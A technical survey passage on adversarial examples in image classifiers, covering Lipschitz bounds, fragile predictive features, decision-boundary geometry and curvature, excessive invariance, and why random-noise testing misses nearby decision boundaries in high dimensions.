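In deeper networks the product is usually far too large. Consider one layer that multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, followed by a layer that does the reverse. Each has norm 10, so the bound is 100, but together the two layers leave positive inputs unchanged. Five such pairs also leave them unchanged, while the bound reaches ten billion. The output can change by as much as the bound only if the change leaving each layer lies in the direction that the next layer stretches most. The bound also doesn't account for neurons that are off, which pass on no change.

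Such a bound can be valid but useless. If 20 layers each have norm 2, the product is about a million. When the top score leads by 10, the predicted class is then guaranteed to stay the same only within an ℓ2 radius of about 0.000007. Changing a single colour value by one of its 255 steps moves the input by 0.004, which is far outside that radius.

### Predictive but fragile features

Slopes and margins describe a trained network but don't explain why training leaves the margins so small. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces the small margins to the data. It defines a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature f is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, and robustly useful if the average stays positive after the worst permitted change to each input. Ordinary training rewards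 useful features equally, whether or not they are robustly useful.

In a small example of the effect on the boundary, x₁ averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class, while x₂ averages +0.01 and −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Both are normally distributed and independent within each class, so they are equally informative. A classifier that uses only x₁ is right 84 per cent of the time, and its boundary is at a distance of 1 from each class's average. The most accurate classifier uses x₁ + 100x₂ and is right 92 per cent of the time, but its boundary is only 0.02 from each average.

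To find out whether photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong class for each CIFAR-10 training image, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. A picture of a dog might then be labelled "cat", so the whole collection looks mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels. When the wrong classes were chosen at random, the network got 63.3 per cent right, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. When all images of a class were given the same wrong label, so that the features a person can see were matched to a wrong answer, it still got 43.7 per cent right. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and obtained 62.0 and 33.4 per cent.

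The explanation also predicts that perturbations should transfer between networks, because networks trained on similar data should pick up similar fragile features. Szegedy and colleagues had already found such transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by perturbations made for the original network.

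A further prediction is that removing the fragile features should let ordinary training produce a stable network. Ilyas and colleagues built a modified training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network, and ordinary training on it did give considerable robustness. Crawford and colleagues found that the benefit fades quickly as the permitted change grows:

| Network (CIFAR-10) | Unaltered images | Attack at 3/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
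|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data, ordinary training | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Modified data, ordinary training | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary data, adversarial training | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |

(Their attack aims for one chosen wrong class, so these percentages are not comparable with AutoAttack results.)

The relabelling experiment is strong evidence that some perturbations contain real information about the classes, but it does not show that all of them do, as Ilyas and colleagues accept. They cite Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that do not transfer and from which a new network learns almost nothing. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the fragile features are, arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

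Researchers also disagree about what the features are. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest that many of them respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to statistical quirks unrelated to the visible object. If so, a network could not drop its fragile features without losing part of what it uses to recognise the object.

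### Tilted boundaries and high dimension

In the two-input example, the line x₁ + 100x₂ = 0 runs almost parallel to the direction in which the data vary most. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, attribute instability to this kind of tilt. Data that hardly vary in some direction barely constrain the boundary there, so it can tilt towards the data without lowering test accuracy. If they are right, perturbations should point mostly along directions of low variation, and penalising large weights should reduce the tilt. The heavily penalised linear classifier of Szegedy and colleagues fits the second prediction, since it needed a perturbation more than twice the usual size.

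Shamir and colleagues' dimpled manifold hypothesis is a curved version of the same idea. They propose that natural images lie near a thin, curved surface in the space of all pixel values, and that training lays the boundary along this surface, with shallow dents that put each example on the correct side. If so, the smallest change that takes an image across the boundary moves it off the surface.

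Both accounts describe where the boundary lies better than they explain why training puts it there. In the example, the tilted boundary is the most accurate one because x₂ is predictive, so tilting and fragile features describe the same thing. The two descriptions differ only if the tilted direction contains no information about the class. In that case, the network trained on relabelled images should have stayed near 10 per cent accuracy.

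Small changes can also flip the output because the classifier makes a few errors and the input has many dimensions. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, a typical coordinate of a random point has size about 1/√n, so nearly all of the surface lies close to any given equator. Any set that covers 1 per cent of the surface is therefore close to almost everything else, and the average distance from a random point to the set is at most about 2.33/√n. For n = 3,072 this bound is 0.042, while two random points are typically 1.41 apart. If a classifier errs on 1 per cent of the sphere, most correctly classified points must have an error nearby. Gilmer and colleagues made this argument, known as concentration of measure, in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018). Sutton, Zhou and colleagues prove a related result in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023). In their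 setting, two classes are spread over many dimensions, and a linear classifier labels almost every point correctly even though a small change would flip almost every answer.

On the sphere, doubling the maximum average distance to 0.084 would require cutting the error rate from 1 per cent to below two in a million. Among real networks, however, the adversarially trained one in the table makes about twice as many errors on unaltered images as the ordinary one, yet is far more stable. Natural images also don't cover a sphere evenly. Concentration of measure limits how stable an imperfect classifier can be on such data, but it doesn't explain why ordinary training produces networks so much less stable than others with the same number of inputs.

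### Learning a false structure

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, describe a task in which each image contains one bright line and a classifier must decide whether it is vertical or horizontal. Every pixel of a vertical-line image is also brighter by a tiny amount a, and every pixel of a horizontal-line image is darker by a. A linear classifier can label every image correctly by adding up the pixels, without detecting the line's direction. Removing this shift, which changes each pixel by only a, brings the image to the classifier's decision boundary.

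Fawzi and colleagues prove that the difference between the average images of the two classes limits how stable any accurate linear classifier can be. Here the averages differ by only 2a per pixel. They conclude that classifiers are unstable because they are too inflexible for the task. A quadratic classifier can use the direction of the line and is much more stable.

Thesing, Antun and Hansen (2019), in *What do AI algorithms actually learn?*, gave a neural network a similar task. They conjecture that deep learning picks up a "false structure", a rule that agrees with the right one on the training data but is simpler and unstable. They trained the network on 60 images of stripes, with a brightness difference of 0.01. It was right on all 1,000 test images with nearly the same brightness code and wrong on all 1,000 with the code reversed, although a person could not tell the two sets apart.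 With a smaller brightness difference, the results did not quite match a rule based on total brightness, so the rule the network learned is uncertain even in this simple case.

In their other experiment, the right answer depended on x₁ in a complicated way, but x₂ also indicated the answer by being either 0 or 0.0001. A network learned to use x₂ from seven examples. Without this clue, 5,000 examples were too few to learn the rule based on x₁, but 10,000 were enough. Thesing and colleagues had shown that this network design could represent the x₁ rule, so an inability to represent it does not explain why the network used x₂.

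The researchers planted the false rule in these experiments themselves, so the results show that networks will learn an unstable shortcut when one is available, but not that photographs contain such shortcuts. The relabelling experiment is better evidence on that point.

### Stable networks that training misses

Bastounis and colleagues prove a theorem using a similar construction. Each input has at least two coordinates between 0 and 1. The right answer depends only on x₁ and alternates between 0 and 1 in stripes that get narrower towards x₁ = 0. The data points lie well inside the stripes, and x₂ is 0 for one answer and a tiny number δ for the other. Even a small ReLU network can classify every point correctly by magnifying x₂.

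Setting x₂ to 0 for every point moves none of them by more than δ and puts them all on a line. Along that line, the score of a network of fixed size can change slope only a limited number of times. With one hidden layer of 10 neurons, the score has at most 11 straight pieces and crosses the threshold at most once in each. If 40 points alternate between the two answers, the network gets at least 14 wrong. This holds however the network was trained, so any network of that size that classifies the original points correctly has errors within δ of some of them. A larger network could separate all the stripes and be both accurate and stable.

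The general theorem covers ReLU networks of any depth, provided that their size is fixed before the data arrive. The examples must come from specially constructed distributions, and there must be enough of them. To guarantee at least q unstable examples, the total number of training and validation examples has to be at least a constant C times

[q(N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)⋯(N_{L−1} + 1)]^{3/2},

where N₁ to N_{L−1} are the widths of the hidden layers. A second lower limit depends on the probability with which the result should hold.

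Bastounis and colleagues conclude that no training method with a fixed network size can remove instability, and that adversarial training improves stability only by reducing performance. This is true of the problems they construct, but the theorem's condition on the number of examples makes it doubtful for real classifiers. For a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, the condition requires about 8 million examples times C, while MNIST has 70,000. With ten such layers, the figure is about 3.5 × 10³⁴. The theorem better supports the narrower claim that training may not find a stable and accurate network even when one exists.

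A second theorem shows that for some training problems a suitable network exists, but no algorithm can find it with a probability better than one half when the data is given to finite precision, however fine.

### Separating shared and individual weaknesses

Crawford and colleagues tested how many perturbations fragile features can explain. They attacked one network, then ran the original and altered images through four others that had the same design but different random starting weights. If the average output of the four changes about as much as it would between ordinary images of the two classes, the perturbation has probably altered a feature of the data. If their average output hardly changes, the perturbation exploits a weakness specific to the attacked network, which the researchers call an adversarial bug.

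Perturbations that succeeded against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network were also tested on four other networks. The other networks' output changed by less than a tenth of the normal difference between classes for 64 per cent of the perturbations at 1/255, 40 per cent at 3/255 and 0.2 per cent at 8/255. Weaknesses specific to one network are therefore common among the smallest perturbations but almost absent at 8/255, the size that robustness tests normally use.

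The two kinds also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that keeps the loss low when the network's weights change slightly, reduced the share of individual weaknesses at 1/255 from 64 to 28 per cent. But the smallest input change that altered a shared feature stayed at 0.013 per pixel, compared with 0.051 in an adversarially trained network.

The same test helps explain why the modified training set gave so little protection at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues found that over 90 per cent of the successful perturbations at that size also affected the other networks trained on the modified set. Ordinary training had apparently rebuilt fragile features from images that were supposed to lack them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* had instead suggested that robust features alone are not enough for a stable network.

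These experiments cover two small image collections and one type of network. A shared response is also limited evidence of a data feature, because networks of the same design could tilt their boundaries in the same direction even if that direction contained no information about the class. Crawford and colleagues addressed this by repeating the relabelling experiment with perturbations chosen to leave the other networks' answers unchanged. With random wrong classes, accuracy on ordinary images fell from 62.0 to 11.3 per cent, close to guessing.

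## The shape of decision regions around ordinary inputs

### How broad the nearby boundary is

An attack on an image finds one route to the decision boundary. The boundary might come close only along that route, like the tip of a spike, or it might run close to the image in many directions. Paiton and colleagues investigated this with 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. They searched for the shortest change δ₁ that made a network misclassify an image, then for the shortest such change δ₂ at right angles to δ₁, then for δ₃ at right angles to both, and so on:

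minimise ‖δₘ‖₂ subject to f(x + δₘ) ≠ f(x) and δₘ·δₖ = 0 for every k < m,

with every pixel of x + δₘ in its permitted range. The search only approximates each minimum, so the lengths are upper limits on the true distances. It stopped at 50 directions per image because of the computing cost, not because it ran out of directions.

The table shows how many of the 100 images had a boundary within a given ℓ2 distance. The counts follow from the accuracies Paiton and colleagues report for two copies of ResNet-50, a common network design. One copy had ordinary training and the other had adversarial training.

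| Distance | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarial, 1st direction | Adversarial, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

A change of length 0.25, spread evenly over 3,072 colour values, moves each value by just over one of its 255 steps. In the ordinary network, 89 images had a boundary within that distance even in the 10th direction. The distance to the boundary grew slowly up to the 50th direction, with most of the increase in the first few. The changes needed to reach the boundary became visible at about the 20th direction for the adversarially trained network, and only beyond the 50th for the ordinary one.

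The boundary could still be farther from the image between these directions. To check, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random mixtures of the directions for each image and used a binary search along each mixture to find where the answer changed. The boundary was usually about as close as it was along the directions themselves, but in a few cases it was much farther away.

A mixture of directions has a recorded distance only if the network's answer changed before a pixel reached its limit. The answer changed in time in at least 40 per cent of the sampled mixtures for the ordinary network and 60 per cent for the adversarially trained one. The averages therefore leave out many mixtures along which no valid image changes the answer. The problem is worse on MNIST, where most pixels are already fully black or white. With only six directions, the boundary of the ordinary MNIST network lay outside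 the valid range about 90 per cent of the time.

Even so, the CIFAR-10 result is strong evidence against the early idea that failures are isolated points scattered among correct answers. An input that makes the network fail has many neighbours that do too. Failures can still be rare under random noise, because a random change to a CIFAR-10 image has only about 13 per cent of its length inside a given set of 50 directions, and the boundary may be far away in the other directions.

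### How the boundary bends

Distance alone does not describe the boundary's shape, so Paiton and colleagues also measured its curvature. At each boundary point there is a unit vector N at right angles to the boundary. The shape operator s gives the rate at which N turns as the point moves along the boundary:

s(v) = −(change in N per unit step in direction v).

On a flat boundary N never turns, so s is zero. On a sphere of radius R, N turns at the rate 1/R in every direction. On other boundaries the rate can depend on the direction, and its extreme values are eigenvalues of s, which are called the principal curvatures. A network with n inputs has n − 1 principal curvatures at each point of the boundary. To measure the bending within a chosen subspace, Paiton and colleagues used P s Pᵀ, where the rows of P are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace.

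Curvature is hard to measure in a ReLU network because the boundary consists of flat pieces joined at creases, like the bent line in the two-neuron example. Its curvature is zero on the pieces and undefined at the creases. Paiton and colleagues therefore trained networks with ELU, a smoother activation function, and studied ten directions for each of 50 images. The boundary curved more in the directions where it was closest to the image than in random ones. Adversarial training made it much flatter, especially near the images. The training method affected the boundary's distance and curvature more than the network's design or test accuracy did.

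An earlier study, *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017), also found that the boundary curves in only a few directions. In two small CIFAR-10 networks, the boundary near 1,000 images was almost flat in most directions, and the curved directions were largely the same for different images. The researchers used 100 training images to build a subspace of 200 shared directions, and the networks were far more sensitive to noise inside this subspace than outside it.

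They also measured what fraction of a change's length lay in the subspace. For adversarial perturbations it was 0.64 in one network and 0.60 in the other, compared with 0.25 for random noise, the value expected by chance for 200 directions out of 3,072. For the difference between two ordinary images it was only about 0.1, so moving from one photograph towards another mostly avoids the directions in which these networks are fragile.

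Curvature also affects how well the gradient predicts the distance to the boundary. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) searched directly for the nearest boundary point in a 12-layer network that separates ships from planes. They also estimated the distance by dividing the margin by the size of its gradient. For inputs very close to the boundary, this estimate was about half the distance found by the search, and for others it was as little as a twentieth. Following the gradient direction until the answer changed gave a distance only 6 per cent too long on average, but in 7 per cent of cases this path left the range of valid images before it reached a boundary.

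### Joining two inputs by a path

A boundary that runs close to so many images might cut a decision region into separate pieces. A region is connected if a continuous path inside it joins any two of its points. A small network can have a disconnected region, as in the earlier example with a strip between two parts, but that example doesn't show whether large trained networks have them.

Fawzi and colleagues looked for paths between two inputs with the same label along which the network's label stays the same. Their procedure first finds the midpoint of the two inputs. If the network gives the midpoint a different label, the procedure moves it to the nearest input it can find with the original label. It then checks sample points along the straight segments that join this point to the two inputs. If any sample has a different label, the procedure repeats on each half.

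The two-neuron network shows why a detour may be necessary. It accepts both (0.1, 0.95) and (0.1, −0.95), with scores of 1.05, but rejects their midpoint (0.1, 0), whose score is 0.2. A path between the two accepted points that turns at (0.6, 0.5) and (0.6, −0.5) stays in the "accept" region. The region is connected but not convex, since a convex region contains the straight line between any two of its points.

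Fawzi and colleagues tried the procedure on CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, using three groups of 1,000 pairs. In the first group, both images were ordinary and had the same label. In the second, the researchers paired an ordinary image with one from a different class, which they had altered until the network gave it the same label. In the third, they paired an ordinary image with random noise altered in the same way. The procedure found a nearly straight path for every pair, but the regions were not convex. A random mixture of two images with the same label kept that label about 80 per cent of the time, while a mixture of five or more usually did not.

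Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found much the same in their network for ships and planes. Of the straight lines between correctly classified test ships, 89 per cent stayed in the "ship" region, and routes through other ships joined the remaining pairs. They conclude that the region is star-shaped, meaning that it contains some point from which a straight line to any other point in the region stays inside it. Their results do not establish this, because a region can have routes with several bends between its points without being star-shaped. The network was also small and fairly weak, receiving only 200 numbers summarising each image and classifying 84 per cent of the test images correctly.

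A failed search would not have proved that a region is disconnected, because each midpoint repair finds one nearby input with the right label, and a different choice might have led to a path. Success is better evidence, but only about the pairs that the researchers tried. The region could still have a small separate pocket that contains none of the inputs in those pairs.

Connected decision regions also don't prevent instability. Two regions can each be connected and still share a long boundary that passes close to ordinary images.

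### Filling a loop with a surface

A connected region can still have a hole. A ring is in one piece, for example, but a loop around its hole can't shrink to a point without leaving the ring. A connected region is simply connected if every loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the region. In three dimensions, a bubble inside the region doesn't stop a loop from shrinking, because the loop can slide around it, but a tunnel right through the region stops any loop that encircles it.

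Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, tested whether loops can shrink by trying to fill them. A loop can shrink to a point inside a region exactly when some continuous surface, a stretched or crumpled disc, fills it without leaving the region. They took four images with the same predicted label and joined them into a loop with the path method of Fawzi and colleagues. The first candidate surface simply blends the four images:

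B(u, v) = (1 − u)(1 − v)x₀₀ + u(1 − v)x₁₀ + (1 − u)v x₀₁ + uv x₁₁,

where u and v run from 0 to 1. A program checks the network's label on a grid of points across the surface. If any label is wrong, it splits the surface into four patches and moves new corners with wrong labels back into the region. It then checks each patch again, leaving the outer loop unchanged. It accepts a patch if every grid point has the right label, or if the patch's four corners do and are at most half a grey level per pixel apart. If patches still fail after 14 rounds of splitting, the loop counts as unresolved.

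The program filled all 6,000 loops that Swaminathan and Akgün tried on six ImageNet classifiers, and none needed more than ten rounds. The blended surface needed no splitting for 6.5 per cent of the loops in one network and 41.5 per cent in another.

Two checks tested whether the program could fail to fill a loop. The first used an artificial region with a known hole. The program correctly left loops around the hole unresolved when the hole's radius was at least half a grey level, but wrongly accepted them when the radius was a quarter of a grey level or less. The second used networks with random weights, adjusted to stop them giving nearly every image the same label. The program filled 877 of 1,520 loops in these networks, compared with all 2,000 in trained networks of the same design. Training may not explain the whole difference, because the 643 unresolved loops may have fillings that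 the program missed, and the adjustment itself altered the regions.

Swaminathan and Akgün then checked two accepted surfaces more closely, at 8,450 points in total. Six points had the wrong label, all in patches that the program had accepted because they were small, so at least one of the surfaces leaves the region in places. The study is good evidence that loops between ordinary images rarely meet a large hole, but it does not prove that the regions are simply connected.

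### Regions that contain too much

The paths that Fawzi and colleagues found also show that a network can be excessively invariant, meaning that it gives the same output to inputs that should get different ones. This fault is the opposite of instability. The region for "puma" contained images of other things and altered noise, all connected to images of real pumas.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, study this fault by looking for images in the preimage of a single list of scores, which is the set of images that get exactly those scores for every class. Such images are hard to find in an ordinary network, which discards information as it computes, so they built an invertible network whose output has as many numbers as its input. For ImageNet, 1,000 of these numbers are the class scores, and the network uses only these to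 choose a class.

An exact test is then possible. Jacobsen and colleagues took the scores from one image and the ignored numbers from another, then ran the network backwards to produce an image that looked like the second but had exactly the scores of the first. They could combine almost any visible content with any set of scores. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5 per cent, close to that of ordinary networks such as ResNet-18. A search that matched the scores approximately gave similar results on ResNet-152, an ordinary network.

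They trace part of the problem to the usual training loss, which does not push a network to use more clues once a few are enough to predict the label. To demonstrate this, they added a single pixel to each MNIST training digit, at a position that identified its class. An ordinary classifier made no errors on the training images but misclassified 74 per cent of test digits without the pixel. The invertible design misclassified 57 per cent.

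As a remedy, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored numbers, and penalised the main network when that classifier succeeded. This lowered the invertible network's error rate from 57 to 35 per cent. The paper's headline improvement of about 38 points is measured against the ordinary design, so the gain from the penalty alone is about 22 points.

### When more stability gives more wrong answers

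If a network's regions are already too large in some directions, pushing the boundary away from every training image could make them even larger. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reported that classifiers trained to withstand small changes were more prone than undefended ones to excessive invariance, which means keeping the same output when the correct label has changed.

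Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explain why no single radius of stability around an image avoids both of two errors. Let ε* be the length of the smallest change to an image x that gives it a different right answer. Because norms are a poor measure of meaning, there are usually longer changes that leave the right answer the same, and a network that is stable only up to ε* may fail on them. If a network classifies x correctly and is stable beyond ε*, it must misclassify the image whose right answer changed at ε*.

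The length of a change to an image does not reliably match how much it alters the image's meaning. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Paiton and colleagues, a change of length 1.12 made a ship look rather like a car at first glance, while a change of length 1.2 left a horse clearly a horse. A norm that always ranked changes by meaning would solve this problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as classifying every input correctly, because such a norm would make it possible to classify perfectly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

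Researchers altered MNIST digits so that people would read them differently. An automated method rotated and shifted training images of other digits, found the closest match to a test digit, and made the test digit more like that match within an ℓ∞ limit. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70 per cent of them agreed on a new digit. At a limit of 0.4, where each pixel could change by up to 40 per cent of the brightness range, 37 per cent of the automated alterations and 88 per cent of the manual ones succeeded.

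For one network, an earlier proof showed that at least 87 per cent of test digits keep their original, correct label under every change of up to 0.4. On the automated alterations, the network gave the original label 96 per cent of the time, but its labels matched the human labels only 63 per cent of the time. On the handmade alterations, they matched 12 per cent of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the network's answer stays the same, and alterations of this size sometimes change the right answer.

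At a limit of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people's new labels for 33 per cent of the relabelled digits, while a network trained to withstand changes of that size agreed for none. These figures come from a few dozen digits at most. Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks at a range of radii and found that agreement fell as the radius grew. Even training at a radius below 0.1 made a network agree with the new labels less often than the undefended one.

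This is possible because the test set does not contain such awkward digits. MNIST images are centred and tidy, so a crude feature can predict the class and also survive large changes. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of fairly bright pixels, which helps to identify an 8 in MNIST but would be a poor guide to handwriting in general. When they added slightly rotated and shifted digits to the training data, the networks agreed with people more often, but still less often than the undefended network did.

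These results do not show that the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 is too large. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that perturbations can change an image's meaning at 25/255 and 32/255 on CIFAR-10, and one case at 16/255 on ImageNet in which a cat takes on the look of a patterned shower curtain. The warning is more relevant to attempts to extend robustness to these larger radii.

### Noise with a confident label

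A decision region can also contain inputs that do not look like anything recognisable. In *Inverting Neural Networks*, Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) choose an output, such as a high probability for "3", and search for inputs that produce it. One of their methods starts from a random image and uses the gradient of the loss to adjust all the pixels until the network produces the chosen output.

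Their other method works backwards through the layers. For a layer that computes Wx + b, it finds one input that gives the required output, then adds a random vector r with Wr = 0, which leaves the output unchanged. A single layer that turns 784 pixels into ten scores has at least 774 independent directions for such vectors, so even the simplest digit classifier gives identical scores to many different images.

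Pattichis and colleagues tested five networks trained on MNIST digits, including two vision transformers. For every generated image they show, the network assigned a probability of at least 0.9 to the chosen digit and at most 0.1 to each of the others. The images from a one-layer network looked faintly like digits, but those from the deeper networks looked like noise. One of the transformers classified 99.8 per cent of ordinary validation digits correctly, yet its images looked the most random.

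A classifier that must choose one of ten digits has to label noise as one of them, so the label itself is not the fault. The high probability is more troubling, because a user might rely on the probability to detect unsuitable inputs. These examples are also easier to produce than an altered photograph, since the search can start anywhere and neither algorithm limits pixel values. Pattichis and colleagues say that the backward method generates every input with a given output. In practice, it draws random samples and discards small parts of each layer to keep the calculation stable, so it returns individual members of a preimage and does not describe the whole set.

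### What happens between the samples

One input is enough to prove that a fault exists, whether it is a noise image with a score of 0.9 or a digit that people read differently from the network. Claims about a whole region are harder to establish. Paiton and colleagues may have missed a nearer boundary, and a path with the right label at every sampled point may cross a thin strip of another region between two samples.

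A Lipschitz constant can rule out a change of answer between samples along a line. Suppose the margin changes by at most K per unit of distance, and two neighbouring samples a distance h apart have positive margins g₁ and g₂. The margin between them can't fall below (g₁ + g₂ − Kh)/2, so the answer can't change if g₁ + g₂ > Kh. In the two-neuron network, K is 2 and the margin is 0.2 all the way from (0.6, 0.5) to (0.6, −0.5). Eleven samples spaced 0.1 apart are therefore enough to prove that this part of the detour stays in the "accept" region, because g₁ + g₂ is 0.4 and Kh is only 0.2.

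Yousefzadeh and O'Leary used the same idea to decide how finely to sample their lines. But in the earlier example of 20 layers with norm 2, they would need about 740,000 samples for a line of length 10 along which the top score always leads by 10, and those samples would prove nothing about inputs off the line.

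## Why random testing misses unstable inputs

The most common way to test a network around one input is to add random noise in all of its dimensions at once and check whether the answer changes. But when the input has thousands of dimensions, such as a photograph, the decision boundary may still be closer than the noise reaches, even if 2,000 noisy copies all keep the correct label.

### The chance of crossing a flat boundary

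In the two-neuron network, the input (0.4, 0) lies 0.1 from the boundary. If we draw points at random from the disc of radius 0.2 around it, about 20 per cent fall on the "accept" side, so a few samples will probably cross the boundary. If each input had 3,072 values and the noise were still twice as long as the distance to the boundary, the same test would practically never cross it.

Sutton and colleagues prove this for a flat boundary. Let x be an input at ℓ2 distance ε from the boundary, and draw z uniformly from the ball of radius δ around x, where δ is at least ε. Then

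P(z is on the other side) ≤ ½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

The proof is short. Put x at the origin, and let ν be the unit vector that points straight at the boundary. A sample crosses if z·ν ≥ ε, so the crossing points form a cap of the ball. The nearest boundary point is p = εν, and every z in the cap satisfies

‖z − p‖² = ‖z‖² − 2ε(z·ν) + ε² ≤ δ² − 2ε² + ε² = δ² − ε².

The cap therefore fits inside a smaller ball of radius √(δ² − ε²) around p, and lies entirely in the half of that ball beyond the boundary. A ball's volume in n dimensions is proportional to the n-th power of its radius, so the cap fills at most ½(√(δ² − ε²)/δ)ⁿ of the original ball, which is the stated bound.

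At δ = 5ε, the smaller ball's radius is only 2 per cent less than the original, but 0.98 raised to the power 3,072 is almost zero. The table gives the bound for several input sizes. The last two are the sizes of CIFAR-10 images and typical ImageNet inputs.

| Number of inputs n | δ = 2ε | δ = 5ε | δ = 10ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| 3,072 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁹³ | 3 × 10⁻²⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |
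| 150,528 | below 10⁻⁹⁴⁰⁰ | below 10⁻¹³³⁴ | below 10⁻³²⁸ |

Sutton and colleagues point out that noise drawn from a cube or a normal distribution also has almost constant length in high dimensions, so it behaves much like noise drawn from a ball.

### How much longer the noise has to be

Random noise of length δ spreads over all n directions, so its component towards the boundary is typically about δ/√n, while an adversarial perturbation puts its whole length into that one direction. The same cancellation made random changes much weaker than chosen ones in the earlier weighted sum.

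In their 2015 paper on linear classifiers, Fawzi and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They take the largest noise length at which at most a share τ of random directions changes the answer, and average it over the data. For τ below 1/12, the ratio of this average to the average distance to the boundary lies between

√n / √(2 ln(2/τ)) and 1 / √(1 − (12τ)^(1/n)).

With n = 3,072 and τ = 1 per cent, noise must be between 17 and 38 times as long as the distance to the boundary before it changes the answer 1 per cent of the time.

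They also tested a linear classifier that separates handwritten 4s from 5s, after scaling every image to length 1. The average adversarial perturbation had length 0.08, while random noise had to have an average length of 0.97 to change 1 per cent of answers. The ratio of about 12 is within the theorem's range of 8.6 to 19 for 784 pixels. Such noise is almost as long as the image, and longer than the average distance (0.72) to the nearest image of the other digit. Two polynomial classifiers, to which the theorem does not apply, had ratios of 10 to 11.

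If the noise has a root-mean-square size of σ per colour value, its component in any one direction has a standard deviation of about σ, whatever the number of pixels. Among 2,000 samples, the largest component towards a flat boundary is usually a little over 3σ. Testing 2,000 samples will therefore tend to reveal the boundary if it lies within about 3.3σ of the input, and will almost certainly miss it at twice that distance.

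For σ = 8/255, this reach is an ℓ2 distance of about 0.1. It would take around 10¹⁵ samples to find a flat boundary at a distance of 0.25. In the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Paiton and colleagues examined, about half of the images had their nearest known boundary between 0.1 and 0.25 away.

### Two thousand noisy copies of each image

Sutton and colleagues compared noise with adversarial perturbations on four image collections. For three, they trained a separate small network for each pair of classes they tested, such as cats and aeroplanes. For the fourth, ImageNet, they used two existing networks, ResNet50 and VGG19, on 20,480 images.

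Their attack moves each image along the gradient of the loss, trying 256 distances between 0 and 5. The shortest distance that changes the answer is ε. They then made 2,000 randomly perturbed copies of each image that the attack had flipped, drawing the perturbations from balls with radii of 1, 2, 5 and 10 times ε. An image counts as flipped by noise if any copy received a wrong label.

| Test images | Open to attack | Flipped at 2ε | Flipped at 5ε | Flipped at 10ε |
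|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| German traffic signs | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | almost none | almost none | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.07% | almost none | almost none | 1.4% |

(The noise columns give percentages of the images that were open to attack. The first three rows are medians over several pairs of classes.)

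Even the flipped images kept their label in most trials. At ten times ε, the network mislabelled 83 of 2,000 noisy copies of one cat picture and only 4 of 2,000 copies of one aeroplane picture. A tester who drew 100 noisy copies of the aeroplane would probably see no failures, although a perturbation a tenth as long as that noise changes the label.

The CIFAR-10 median at ten times ε is typical of only five of the nine pairs behind it. Noise flipped between 41 and 45 per cent of the images in those five pairs, but between 6 and 17 per cent in the other four.

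### Why strong noise succeeds more often than the bound allows

For a flat boundary at distance ε, the bound at 10ε is 10⁻⁷ per sample, so 2,000 samples should change the network's output for at most 0.02 per cent of CIFAR-10 images. The measured rate is 40.57 per cent, about 2,000 times higher. The rate at 5ε is also far above the bound, so at least one assumption of the theorem must fail for these networks.

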